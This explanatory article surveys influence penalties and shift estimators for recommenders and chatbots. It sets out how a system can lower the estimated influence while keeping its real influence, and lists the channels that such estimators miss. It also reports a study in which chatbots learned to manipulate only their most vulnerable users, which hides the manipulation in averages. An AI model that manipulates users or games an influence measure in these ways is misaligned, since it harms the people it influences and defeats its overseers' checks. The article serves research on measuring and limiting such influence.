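# Can a system penalized for influencing people hide its influence from the measure?

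## What is an influence penalty, and why would a predictor need one?

An influence penalty is a term in a machine-learning system's training objective that lowers the system's score as its estimated influence on people rises. Influence here means any change that the system's outputs cause in people or in who uses the system. The idea developed around recommender systems, which choose the articles, videos or posts a person sees. A news recommender is the simplest example of why a designer might want such a penalty.

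Suppose a news site trains its recommender to predict which article each reader will click, and scores it by the share of clicks it gets right. The site has 100 readers. Fifty have steady habits, and the recommender predicts 90 percent of their clicks. The other fifty read widely, and it predicts 60 percent of theirs, so its overall accuracy is 75 percent. The site wants the recommender to raise that figure by modeling the wide readers better. But if 25 of the wide readers stopped visiting, accuracy among the remaining readers would rise to 80 percent, even though the recommender had learned nothing and nobody's habits had changed. If everyone stayed, but seeing similar articles narrowed the wide readers' interests until the recommender could predict 80 percent of their clicks, overall accuracy would rise to 85 percent.

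Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Distributional shift is a change over time in the data that a system meets. Most of it isn't caused by the system, as when a crash predictor trained on summer data meets snowy roads in winter. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. It takes two forms. Covariate shift is a change in who uses the service, as when inflammatory coverage attracts readers with extreme views and puts off moderate ones. Concept shift is a change in what a given user wants. For instance, exposure to a false story tends to make it seem more accurate, and so presumably makes similar stories more appealing. In symbols, covariate shift alters P(x), the distribution of users x, and concept shift alters P(y|x), the distribution of clicks y for a given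 user. Krueger and colleagues built both into a simulated news site and measured them separately. Separate measures are useful because a survey of the remaining readers' tastes would leave out everyone who had gone.

Such shifts need not be bad. A system that warns drivers of imminent collisions is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts. The shift in the news site's case is objectionable because it raises the score without serving the score's purpose, which was to predict the interests that readers already had.

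### A forecast that pays off one round later

To find out which training methods exploit such shifts, Krueger and colleagues designed a prediction problem small enough to solve by hand. In each round a learner forecasts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers have a mean of zero, so the best forecast for each, taken by itself, is zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but it drops to zero for one round whenever the learner's previous forecast of y₂ was above 0.5.

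The expected squared error from forecasting a value c for a number with mean zero and variance v is v + c². A forecast just above 0.5 for y₂ therefore raises the expected error on that target from 1 to slightly more than 1.25. In the following round y₁ is exactly zero, so the learner can forecast it without error and avoid an expected error of σ². The bad forecast reduces total error whenever σ² exceeds the error it adds. With σ² = 1, the net reduction is about 0.75. Because the effect lasts a single round, the learner has to repeat the bad forecast to keep the benefit, and over T rounds the total reduction approaches (T − 1)(σ² − 0.25). This is zero when T = 1, so an objective that counts only the present round never favors the bad forecast. The forecast of 0.5 also carries no information about y₂, so a learner that settles there is using the forecast for something other than predicting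 y₂ accurately.

Whether a learner does settle there depends on more than the payoff, and Krueger and colleagues separate the possibilities with four terms:

- An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would improve performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would, with enough capacity and training, come to show the behavior more often than chance.
- It is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.
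- It is *pursued* if the learner actually shows the behavior.

In the two-number problem, the incentive exists across rounds whenever σ² is above 0.25. But ordinary gradient descent adjusts each forecast to reduce the current round's error, which always pushes the forecast of y₂ back toward zero. Next round's variance isn't part of the calculation, so the incentive stays hidden, though Krueger and colleagues found that an outer loop of selection among many learners can reveal it. The test set in ordinary machine learning is a more familiar example. Any model would score better by fitting the test answers, and engineers hide that incentive by withholding the answers from training.

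A system may also fail to pursue an incentive that its training method reveals. A particular recommender may be unable to work out which recommendations drive readers away, or another strategy may raise its score more. Good behavior is therefore hard to interpret. A recommender that doesn't influence its audience may have no incentive to do so, an incentive that its training method hides, or an incentive that it has so far lacked the data to act on. In the last two cases, a change of training method or a larger model could end the good behavior.

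### Stable and optimal predictors

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave its name to the general theory of predictions that alter their targets. In its example, a bank forecasts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Each model θ induces its own distribution of data, D(θ). A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it induces, so that retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it induces is lower than any rival's loss on the data that rival induces. Stability compares models on a fixed population, whereas optimality lets the population change with the model, so a predictor can come closer to optimality by steering the population.

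A coin whose bias depends on the published forecast shows the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one. The coin lands heads with probability 0.7, plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast probability of heads exceeds one half. This is one setting of an example that Perdomo and colleagues solve in general. The stable forecast is 75 percent, and the coin then lands heads 75 percent of the time, for an expected squared error of 0.1875. The optimal forecast is about 83 percent. The coin then lands heads only about 77 percent of the time, but the expected squared error falls to 0.1833, because overstating the chance of heads makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

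Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, split the loss of a new model θ, introduced while an older model φ shapes the data, into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the plus sign is the loss under current conditions, and a predictor reduces it by learning in the ordinary sense. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by moving the population, so reducing it means steering the population.

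Ordinary retraining does not optimize for the gain from steering people. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learning method whose average regret vanishes converges to stability, however the population responds. But a stable predictor can still influence people a great deal, as the bank does, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Many recommenders also no longer train on immediate clicks alone. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend toward optimizing engagement over long periods, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Over a long period, such a system can increase engagement by shifting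 a user toward tastes for which the site has more content, or toward strong tastes, which may produce more engagement than mild ones.

### Subtracting influence from the score

Their remedy is to estimate, before a recommender goes live, how it would change its users' preferences, and to train it against changes that depart from some baseline, such as the course that preferences would take under random recommendations. Stripped of detail, an influence penalty has the form

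training score = task score − λ × estimated influence

where the weight λ sets how much task performance the designer will give up for a given reduction in the estimate. The two-number problem shows the penalty working perfectly. Let the estimate be 1 whenever the forecast of y₂ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The trick now costs 0.25 + λ, and with σ² = 1 any λ above 0.75 makes the honest forecast the best one. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, accordingly count a heavy penalty on influence among the possible ways to remove an incentive, as opposed to hiding it. A different line of work would keep consequences out of training from the start: Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a predictor whose training never rewards the downstream effects of its predictions.

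The quantity in the formula is influence, which is broader than manipulation. Manipulation is influence that the people affected would have good reason to object to. An article that corrects a reader's false belief influences the reader without manipulating them. Researchers disagree about exactly where the line is. Carroll, Chan and colleagues sort the existing definitions by four features: whether the system gains from the effect, whether its behavior reflects something like planning toward the effect, whether people are unaware of the attempt, and whether it harms them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation, which circumvents a person's capacity to reason, from rational persuasion, which offers facts and arguments that the person can examine and reject. In their experiments, with 10,101 participants in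 three countries, the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's messages did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behavior. Counting suspicious-looking outputs is therefore a poor substitute for estimating their effects.

An example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) suggests why it is hard to penalize manipulation alone. A system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every further showing at +100. His total rating is positive from the third showing on, so a system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. Most people would object to this. But the same numbers can also describe a change that seems desirable,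 so a designer cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is legitimate.

Penalizing all departures from a baseline avoids that judgment, but it also penalizes changes that people would welcome. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change someone's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, since good arguments and evidence change people too. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form preferences partly through interaction with the systems they use, so designers cannot leave preferences untouched and can only govern how they change.

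### What a low reading can mean

In the two-number problem, the estimate is exact and the learner can exert influence in only one way, which the estimate covers. Neither is true of a news site, where the estimate comes from a model of how people change. That model is fitted to past behavior and includes only the kinds of change that somebody chose to model. A system trained against such an estimate can raise its score by reducing its influence, or by lowering the estimate while its influence remains.

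The latter is Goodharting, which means improving a measure in ways that do not improve, or that worsen, what it was meant to measure. The word comes from Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which improving the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. With an influence penalty, the estimate of influence would keep falling in both forms, while actual influence would stay the same in the weak form and rise in the strong form. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount; frequent large discrepancies favor the strong form. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign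 Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to discrepancies that depend on the goal. That is probably the relevant case here, since a model fitted to ordinary recommendations is likely to err most about recommendations that change people in unusual ways. Light testing may not reveal the problem, because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, a measure can hold up under weak optimization and fail abruptly under strong optimization.

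A low reading could therefore mean either that the system has little influence or that the estimator does not detect the influence it has, and the number alone is not enough to determine which.

This ambiguity arises even when nobody is training against the measure. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current politics 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It did not detectably change party allegiance or affective polarization, which compares how warmly people feel toward the two parties. Those are both reasonable quantities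 to measure, but an estimator built on them would have returned roughly zero. An estimator that measured influence by turning the algorithm off would also have returned roughly zero, because people who had followed conservative activist accounts under the algorithmic feed kept following them afterward.

Averaging over users can also hide influence. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. In some runs, only 2 percent of these users were vulnerable to manipulation. The chatbots learned to pick out those users and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest, so the manipulation would barely affect an average over all users.

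## How does an estimator put a number on influence?

A shift estimator takes a policy, a rule that decides what to show a person based on what they have already seen and clicked, and returns a number for how much that policy would change people. The most detailed design, which Carroll and colleagues proposed for recommender systems in 2022, uses ordinary logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what people clicked.

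### From clicks to preferences

The method describes an item by a list of features, x, and a person's preferences by a matching list of weights, u. The item's value to that person is x·u, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. In the slides for a talk on the method, Carroll and colleagues use sensationalized news and dry journalism as their example of opposing tastes. If a reader's weights are 0.4 for sensational stories and 0.6 for dry ones, a purely sensational story, x = (1, 0), is worth 0.4 to that reader, and a purely dry one, x = (0, 1), is worth 0.6. The paper calls this value engagement, although a real site records only clicks.

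Inferring u from clicks requires a choice model, an assumed rule linking preferences to choices. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit, a standard model from economics in which the chance of choosing an item from those on offer is proportional to e^(β x·u). A higher β means people more reliably pick the item they value more. If the site offers our reader one story of each kind, the reader picks the dry one 55 percent of the time when β is 1 and 69 percent when β is 4.

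The method takes the choice model as known. One likely reason is that only the product of β and u appears in the formula, so doubling every preference weight and halving β leaves all the clicks unchanged. Unless something else fixes the scale, no amount of click data can distinguish a person with strong tastes who chooses erratically from one with mild tastes who chooses consistently. Another reason, given by Carroll and colleagues, is that Baum-Welch, the usual algorithm for learning a hidden state and its link to observations together, assumes that the state changes linearly and has a known number of dimensions. They expect neither assumption to hold for people.

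With the choice model fixed, a neural network can learn the rest. They train a transformer, the kind of sequence model that also underlies chatbots, on logged slates (the sets of items shown) and the click that followed each one. At every step the network outputs a probability distribution over the person's next preferences, and the choice model converts this into a prediction about the next click:

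P(click | history, slate) = Σᵤ P(click | u, slate) × P(u | history)

Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the clicks people made. Say β is 4 and the network gives equal probability to a reader having weights (0.4, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.4). It then predicts that the reader will choose the dry story half the time. If readers with that history choose it 69 percent of the time, training shifts probability toward (0.4, 0.6). The data don't include preferences, but what people have seen affects what they click later, so a network that predicts clicks well has to capture, at least implicitly, how exposure changes preferences. Such a network is a human-dynamics model, the part of the estimator that predicts how people change.

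### Simulating a recommender that nobody has used

To forecast the effect of a new policy, the program starts from a person's log, and the network estimates their next preferences. The new policy chooses a slate, and the program draws a simulated click from the predicted distribution. The program adds the slate and click to the log as if they were real, then repeats the cycle up to the chosen horizon. Averaging many runs gives the expected preferences at each future step. For a new user, the program starts from an empty log.

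The old recommender has already influenced today's users. If it has pushed someone's tastes to an extreme, a forecast that starts from those tastes will miss part of what a recommender can do. So the paper adds a second procedure, which estimates what the same person's preferences would have been under a different policy from the beginning. One network infers the person's initial preferences from later clicks, and another uses them to predict how the preferences would have developed under the alternative policy. The penalty depends on this procedure because the penalty compares each simulated user with the same user under a baseline. In the paper's tests, these counterfactual estimates were generally somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts.

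Newer simulators could take over part of this work. *SimUSER* (2025) uses language models to simulate users. In one experiment, 50 simulated users were shown recommendations for only action and horror films, and rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. Ratings of action and horror films tended to rise, particularly after 20 pages, while very different genres generally received lower ratings. The direction of these changes fits the exposure effect, in which repeated contact with something increases liking for it, but doesn't establish that simulated users change as much or as fast as real ones.

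*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender to raise engagement, using a learned model of user engagement, and tests policies in simulated ten-turn sessions. A company with a simulator like this already has much of what it needs to estimate influence, but it would still have to add a measure of preferences and a baseline to compare them with.

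### Distance from a baseline

The baseline is the course of change that counts as no influence. Carroll and colleagues propose two baselines. The simpler one holds the person's initial preferences fixed, so any departure from them counts as influence. They call this "very crude" because people's tastes change even without a recommender.

The second baseline, natural preference shifts, is meant to account for that. Ideally, it would describe how preferences would develop in someone who could see and absorb everything on the site and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the baseline instead uses the preferences a user would develop under random recommendations. These still show only some of the content, but no policy steers the selection.

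They describe both baselines as "safe shifts" in a fairly weak sense. A designer trusts these changes not to be especially problematic, and a large departure from them is a reason to investigate. The label does not imply that the baseline changes are good for people or that every other change is bad.

The distance between the induced preferences and a baseline is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ(induced) − xₜ·uₜ(baseline)]

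where E is the average over simulated futures and xₜ is the item that the person picks at step t under the policy being tested. The same items appear in both terms. D is therefore the extra value that people place on their picks because their preferences followed the policy's course instead of the baseline's.

Suppose a policy gets our reader to pick a sensational story twice. The reader's weights move from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.5) at the first step and (0.9, 0.3) at the second. Under random recommendations, they would have been (0.4, 0.6) at the first step and (0.5, 0.6) at the second.

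| Value of the sensational story, judged by | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced preferences | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Initial preferences | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Natural preferences | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The distance from initial preferences, D₁, is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. The distance from natural preferences, D₂, is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. The reader's falling interest in dry journalism doesn't affect either figure, because the reader picked no dry stories. D is negative when the baseline preferences would have valued the picks more highly, so it isn't a distance in the mathematical sense. Carroll and colleagues present D as one option that a designer could easily replace.

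### From distance to training score

The training objective adds up engagement as judged by three sets of preferences. Write V for total engagement under the induced preferences, V₁ for the value of the same picks under initial preferences, and V₂ for their value under natural ones. The recommender's score is

V + ν₁V₁ + ν₂V₂

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights that the designer chooses. This looks like a sum of rewards with no penalty in it. But D₁ is V − V₁ and D₂ is V − V₂, so substituting gives

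V + ν₁(V − D₁) + ν₂(V − D₂) = (1 + ν₁ + ν₂)V − ν₁D₁ − ν₂D₂

which is engagement, scaled up, minus a penalty for each distance. With both weights at 1, the sensational policy scores 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 3.2. The right-hand side gives the same figure: 3 × 1.5 − 0.7 − 0.6.

Another policy gets the reader to pick two dry stories and leaves the weights at (0.4, 0.6). Its engagement is 1.2, so a recommender trained on engagement alone would choose the sensational policy. But all three sets of preferences value the dry stories at 1.2, for a total score of 3.6. If the two weights are equal, the dry policy scores higher whenever they exceed 3/7, or about 0.43.

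The algebra also limits how severe the penalty can be. Dividing the score by 1 + ν₁ + ν₂ doesn't change which policy scores highest, and it leaves V minus the two distances, where the weights on the distances always add up to less than 1. Carroll and colleagues weight the three terms equally in their experiments, so each distance has an effective weight of one third. The limit matters because subtracting both distances at full weight would give V − D₁ − D₂ = V₁ + V₂ − V, and a recommender could then raise its score by making people like their picks less.

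As ν₁ and ν₂ grow, V's share of the score shrinks toward zero, leaving engagement judged by baseline preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues examined this limiting case in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, treating each baseline as a separate objective. Judging everything by initial preferences can lock a person into them. In their example, Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, and a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them himself. Using natural preferences instead allows for changes that would have happened anyway, but gives the system no reason to help Charlie improve beyond those changes.

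Neither limit rules out influence, because however large the weights become, the objective can still reward influence when a person's baseline preferences favor its results. Another case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life. His baseline preferences still favor poetry, so an assistant judged by them should push him into a life he will regret.

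A hard limit on change would rule out that possibility, at least for changes that the estimator measures. Kanwal and Tran sketch one in their 2026 paper. At each step they measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the policy and under a baseline policy. The total must stay within a budget, and no single step may exceed a cap. They don't specify which distance to use. If we add up the absolute differences in each weight, our reader is 0.3 away from the natural baseline at the first step and 0.7 at the second, for a total of 1.0. This total is larger than D₂ because it includes the lost interest in dry journalism. A budget of 0.5 would exclude the sensational policy no matter how much engagement it produced, whereas under a penalty enough extra engagement can always outweigh the influence. The proposal is purely formal, and Kanwal and Tran have not tested it or said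 how large the budget should be.

Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on their objective inside the learned simulator, and found that the penalized ones kept simulated users closer to both baselines but got somewhat less engagement. The pseudocode in the appendix adds D to the reward instead of subtracting it, presumably by mistake. A recommender trained that way would get more reward for shifting people's preferences, so anyone reproducing the work should follow the formulas in the text.

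### What the estimate assumes

The estimate's accuracy depends on the choice model, which the designer has to supply. It also depends on having varied logs, because forecasting the effect of a new policy means predicting how people respond to sequences of items that no earlier policy has shown them. The simulated logs in the experiments were well suited to this. In half of them, the recommender chose evenly among 72 kinds of slate, each centered on a particular type of content. In the other half, it showed the random baseline's own slate 80 percent of the time. About 40 percent of all logged slates were therefore identical to the ones that define natural preferences. A commercial site has probably shown people far less random content, so its estimate of the natural baseline would involve more extrapolation.

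The baseline also has to be a sensible standard of comparison. Random slates reproduce a site's mix of content, which the simulation spread evenly across all tastes. If four in five stories on a site were sensational, most random recommendations would be too, and a drift toward sensational news could count as natural. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that it is hard to specify what would happen if a system did nothing, and they recommend more caution where this is especially hard. Kanwal and Tran say the right comparison depends on the setting. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, while an educational system might be compared with a human tutor.

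### Estimators for chatbots

A chatbot has no slates or clicks, and much of its influence is on what people believe. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that influence with a second language model that stands in for the listener. After each of the chatbot's statements, the stand-in rates how strongly the listener now believes each fact on a list. In one of the paper's four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and the facts are features of the house.

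These reports are used to compute two numbers. Deceptive regret, which comes from earlier work, is the average change in belief per statement, regardless of direction. Belief misalignment, which the paper proposes, is the increase in the listener's total error over the conversation, divided by the number of statements. Suppose a house is small and has no garage, and the buyer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that it is spacious and a 50 percent chance that it has a garage. The seller calls the house spacious, which raises the buyer's belief that it is spacious to 90 percent, then admits that there is no garage, which lowers the buyer's belief in a garage to 10 percent. Deceptive regret is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. Belief misalignment is zero, because the buyer's total error is 1.0 both before and after the conversation. If the seller had also lied about the garage and raised that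 belief to 90 percent, both measures would be 0.4.

Deceptive regret measures influence in general, not just deception, relative to the listener's previous beliefs. Belief misalignment comes closer to measuring manipulation, but it works only where someone can specify the truth, as with the features of a house, and a lie and an honest statement can cancel out in its score. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness, and their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.74 with deceptive regret. Abdulhai and colleagues then used belief misalignment as a training signal, which makes it a working counterpart to the recommender penalty.

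Those ratings concern how deceptive a dialogue appears to an observer. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict how far a real listener's beliefs will move. In the study, 1,035 people discussed everyday problems with a chatbot, which in some conditions had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it. Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The models' predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, which means they accounted for about 9 to 25 percent of the variation. Some models systematically overestimated the size of the changes and others underestimated it, so a penalty built on one of these models would have the same bias.

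The choice of simulated listener can reverse the sign of the estimate. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares an ordinary language model playing the listener with a simulator that tracks the listener's beliefs in a Bayesian network, which specifies how each belief depends on others. With the same unsophisticated persuader, the measured change in belief was +0.076 for the ordinary model and −0.069 for the network. Switching simulators also changed how leading language models ranked as persuaders, so two developers who each penalized the most persuasive candidate could penalize different ones if they used different simulators.

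## What kinds of influence does the estimate leave out?

A shift estimator reduces a change in people to one number, using features that a designer has chosen, such as readers' weights for sensational and dry news. Even a large change adds nothing to the number if those features stay the same. An unseen channel is a route of influence that the estimator does not respond to. Some follow from the formula and would remain even if the designer knew exactly how every user would change. Most exist because the designer left something about people or time out of the model.

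### Distances that ignore some differences

Statisticians face the same problem when they compare two probability distributions, such as the views of a site's readers under two different recommenders. One family of measures, the integral probability metrics, starts from a set F of test functions, each of which turns a reader's views into a number. The distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference in averages that any function in the set produces:

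d(P, Q) = sup |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|, over all f in F

*Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) likens this to observing the two populations through the functions in F. If F contains only readers' interest in sport and in the weather, their politics can change completely while the distance stays at zero.

In *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009) work out what several such sets respond to. One gives only the distance between the two populations' means. Another gives zero whenever the means and the covariances (which measure how two quantities vary together) match, even if the populations differ greatly in other ways.

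Suppose 200 readers each support or oppose three policies, with 25 readers holding each of the eight possible combinations of views. A year later, 50 readers oppose all three policies, and for each pair of policies, 50 readers support that pair and oppose the third. Every policy still has 100 supporters, and every pair still has 50 joint supporters, so the distance is zero. But a reader's positions on any two policies now determine their position on the third, whereas the three positions used to be independent.

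A larger set of functions closes this gap. *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) states a condition under which a distance of zero guarantees identical distributions. The set of all polynomials in the measured quantities meets this condition if those quantities stay within a bounded range. But a designer has only samples of people, which limits how much a larger set can help. Sriperumbudur and colleagues note that for some of the largest sets, including all bounded continuous functions, the distance between two samples need not approach the true distance as the samples grow. For many smaller sets that still distinguish every pair of distributions, they construct pairs that differ substantially but have an arbitrarily small distance between them, so a test on finite data could easily miss the difference.

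No choice of F can capture influence on something that wasn't measured. For example, if F depends only on a reader's click preferences, it has the same value for two readers who have the same click preferences but opposite beliefs.

### A reversed taste that adds nothing to D

The distance D in Carroll and colleagues' penalty also leaves out some changes in a person. At each step it counts only the part of a change that lies along the features of the item the person picked, which is why it did not count the earlier reader's falling interest in dry journalism.

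In their simulation, preferences and items are points on a circle, so the squares of the two weights add up to 1. Suppose the first weight is a reader's taste for crime stories and the second is the reader's attitude to immigration, from hostile (negative) to sympathetic (positive). Under the baseline, the reader's weights would have been (0.6, 0.8). The recommender's policy changes them to (0.6, −0.8), and the reader picks a pure crime story, x = (1, 0). That story is worth 0.6 under either set of weights, so D is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, although the reader's attitude to immigration has reversed. D misses the reversal even though the estimator has both sets of weights exactly right.

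With two features, the mirror image is the only change that leaves D at zero for a given pick. Real systems use more features. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives a usual range of 20 to 100 for matrix factorization, a standard method that learns the features from past behavior. With 100 features and no restriction to a circle, a single pick leaves 99 independent directions in which a person's weights can move without affecting D. The recommender also decides which items a person can pick from, so its policy helps determine which directions affect D.

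Varied picks let D capture some of the influence it would otherwise miss. If the same reader next picks a story hostile to immigration, x = (0, −1), the story is worth 0.8 under the induced weights and −0.8 under the baseline weights, so D rises by 1.6. D therefore reflects a changed taste only once the recommender serves that taste. Adding up the absolute differences between the weights would have given 1.6 at the first step, before the reader picked anything hostile. But that measure would also penalize changes in tastes that the recommender never uses.

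A negative D is a further problem because it raises the training score. This happened when Carroll and colleagues trained a penalized recommender with full knowledge of how its simulated users change. The users' picks were worth 5.28 in total under their induced preferences and 6.21 under their initial ones, so D relative to initial preferences was −0.93, even though the users' preferences had moved.

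### Beliefs and moods

A reader can change which side they support in a war without becoming any more or less interested in war coverage. In an experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president than people who stayed on the chronological feed. They also became 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. An estimator that represents people only by their tastes for topics cannot represent either change.

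In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the only beliefs that affect preferences are a user's expectations about what the feed will show next. They expect real people's preferences to depend on beliefs about the world too, and they warn that capturing these effects might take much more data, and more varied data, than their method used. Their model also omits changes in mood, though they cite experimental evidence that a social media feed can cause them.

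Surveys of randomly assigned groups can reveal changes in belief, but only if they include questions about the beliefs that changed. Gauthier and colleagues included questions about policy priorities and current events because they thought views on these might be less rigid than party loyalty. A mood may pass before a final survey, so measuring it would require surveying the same people repeatedly while they use the system.

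### Who stays, who leaves and who joins

Users in Carroll and colleagues' simulation must pick an item from every slate, so they can never leave. The researchers call this assumption unrealistic and propose adding a "no choice" option. That would let a simulated user skip a slate, but the model would need a further change to represent someone who never comes back.

*Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives an example in which the best policy drives people away. A site has equal numbers of two types of user and cannot tell them apart. It offers two categories of content, and a user leaves after the first item they dislike.

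| Chance of liking an item | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First category | 95% | 10% |
| Second category | 79% | 81% |

Always recommending the second category earns an average of 4.01 likes per user. Always recommending the first earns 9.55, because type 1 users stay long enough to like 19 items each. When the system always recommends the first category, 90 percent of type 2 users leave in the first round, so the share of recommendations that users like rises from 52.5 percent in that round to about 87 percent in the next. D compares preferences, and nobody's preferences have changed, so it stays at zero. The average counts every user, including those who left, and it is higher under this policy because type 1 users gain more likes than type 2 users lose.

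People can also leave when training takes no account of departures. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender trained only to reduce its prediction errors on current visitors. Users have fixed tastes and visit more often after a good match and less often after a bad one. If the features of majority and minority users are hard enough to tell apart, and the majority's share of users stays above a threshold, the minority eventually stops visiting.

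They also examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Nearly half of the listeners who mostly played less popular items went 30 consecutive days without using the service, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular items. These logs fit the model but do not show that recommendations caused the difference, since listeners with unusual tastes might leave any service sooner.

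Arrivals can amplify the effect. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simulated platform with 495 users in one group and 505 in another. Each user has a chance of receiving a recommendation, 40 percent in the smaller group and 50 percent in the larger. Anyone who doesn't receive one leaves, and a newcomer immediately replaces them. Newcomers tend to resemble the people already there. In the first round, about 297 members of the smaller group and 253 of the larger one leave. If newcomers match the initial mix, the smaller group falls to about 470. As later newcomers match the changing mix, the group shrinks to a small fraction of the platform. An estimator that starts from people's logs misses those who would have joined but didn't, because they have no logs.

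To measure departures, researchers have to decide before the test begins whom to count. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) does this in a live experiment on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform, with more than 20,000 users in each of two groups. One group received recommendations designed to retain users, and the other received ones designed to produce as many matches as possible. The researchers took everyone who had been active at least once before the test and counted those who were not active at all during it, so people who left stayed in the calculation. They also checked whether companies were leaving, in case the platform was keeping job seekers at the companies' expense.

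This method does not count arrivals. For those, a platform could run different recommenders in different regions and compare who signs up.

Departures can also distort measurements of every other kind of influence. In the X experiment, 22.7 percent of participants who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9 percent of those who did not. Gauthier and colleagues had to check that this difference did not explain their results.

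### Changes that cancel in an average

D is an average over simulated users, so it can be small even when a few people are strongly affected, as when the chatbots described earlier manipulated only the 2 percent of users who were vulnerable. Negative values make this worse by offsetting large positive ones. If D is 5 for 20 readers out of 1,000 and −0.1 for the other 980, who have come to like their picks slightly less than they would have under the baseline, the average is only 0.002.

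Averaging across all participants would also have hidden most of the X experiment's main finding. The effect on political opinions appeared among the 24 percent of participants who were using the chronological feed when the study began. Averaging their shift of 0.12 standard deviations with no shift among everyone else gives about 0.03, and many studies have too few participants to distinguish an effect that small from zero.

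Reporting results for separate groups helps when researchers choose the right groups beforehand. Otherwise, they can compare extremes, such as the share of people under each policy who use a site for more than six hours a day. They cannot tell which individuals the system changed, because they observe each person under only one policy.

An average can also stay the same while people move apart. De Pasquale and colleagues represent each person's opinion on a topic as a number between 0 and 1. The recommender shows content with a stance of 1 to people above 0.5 and content with a stance of 0 to everyone else, and each item moves the person's opinion some fraction of the way toward its stance. If that fraction is a tenth, two people who start at 0.6 and 0.4 reach 0.86 and 0.14 after ten items, while their average stays at 0.5 throughout.

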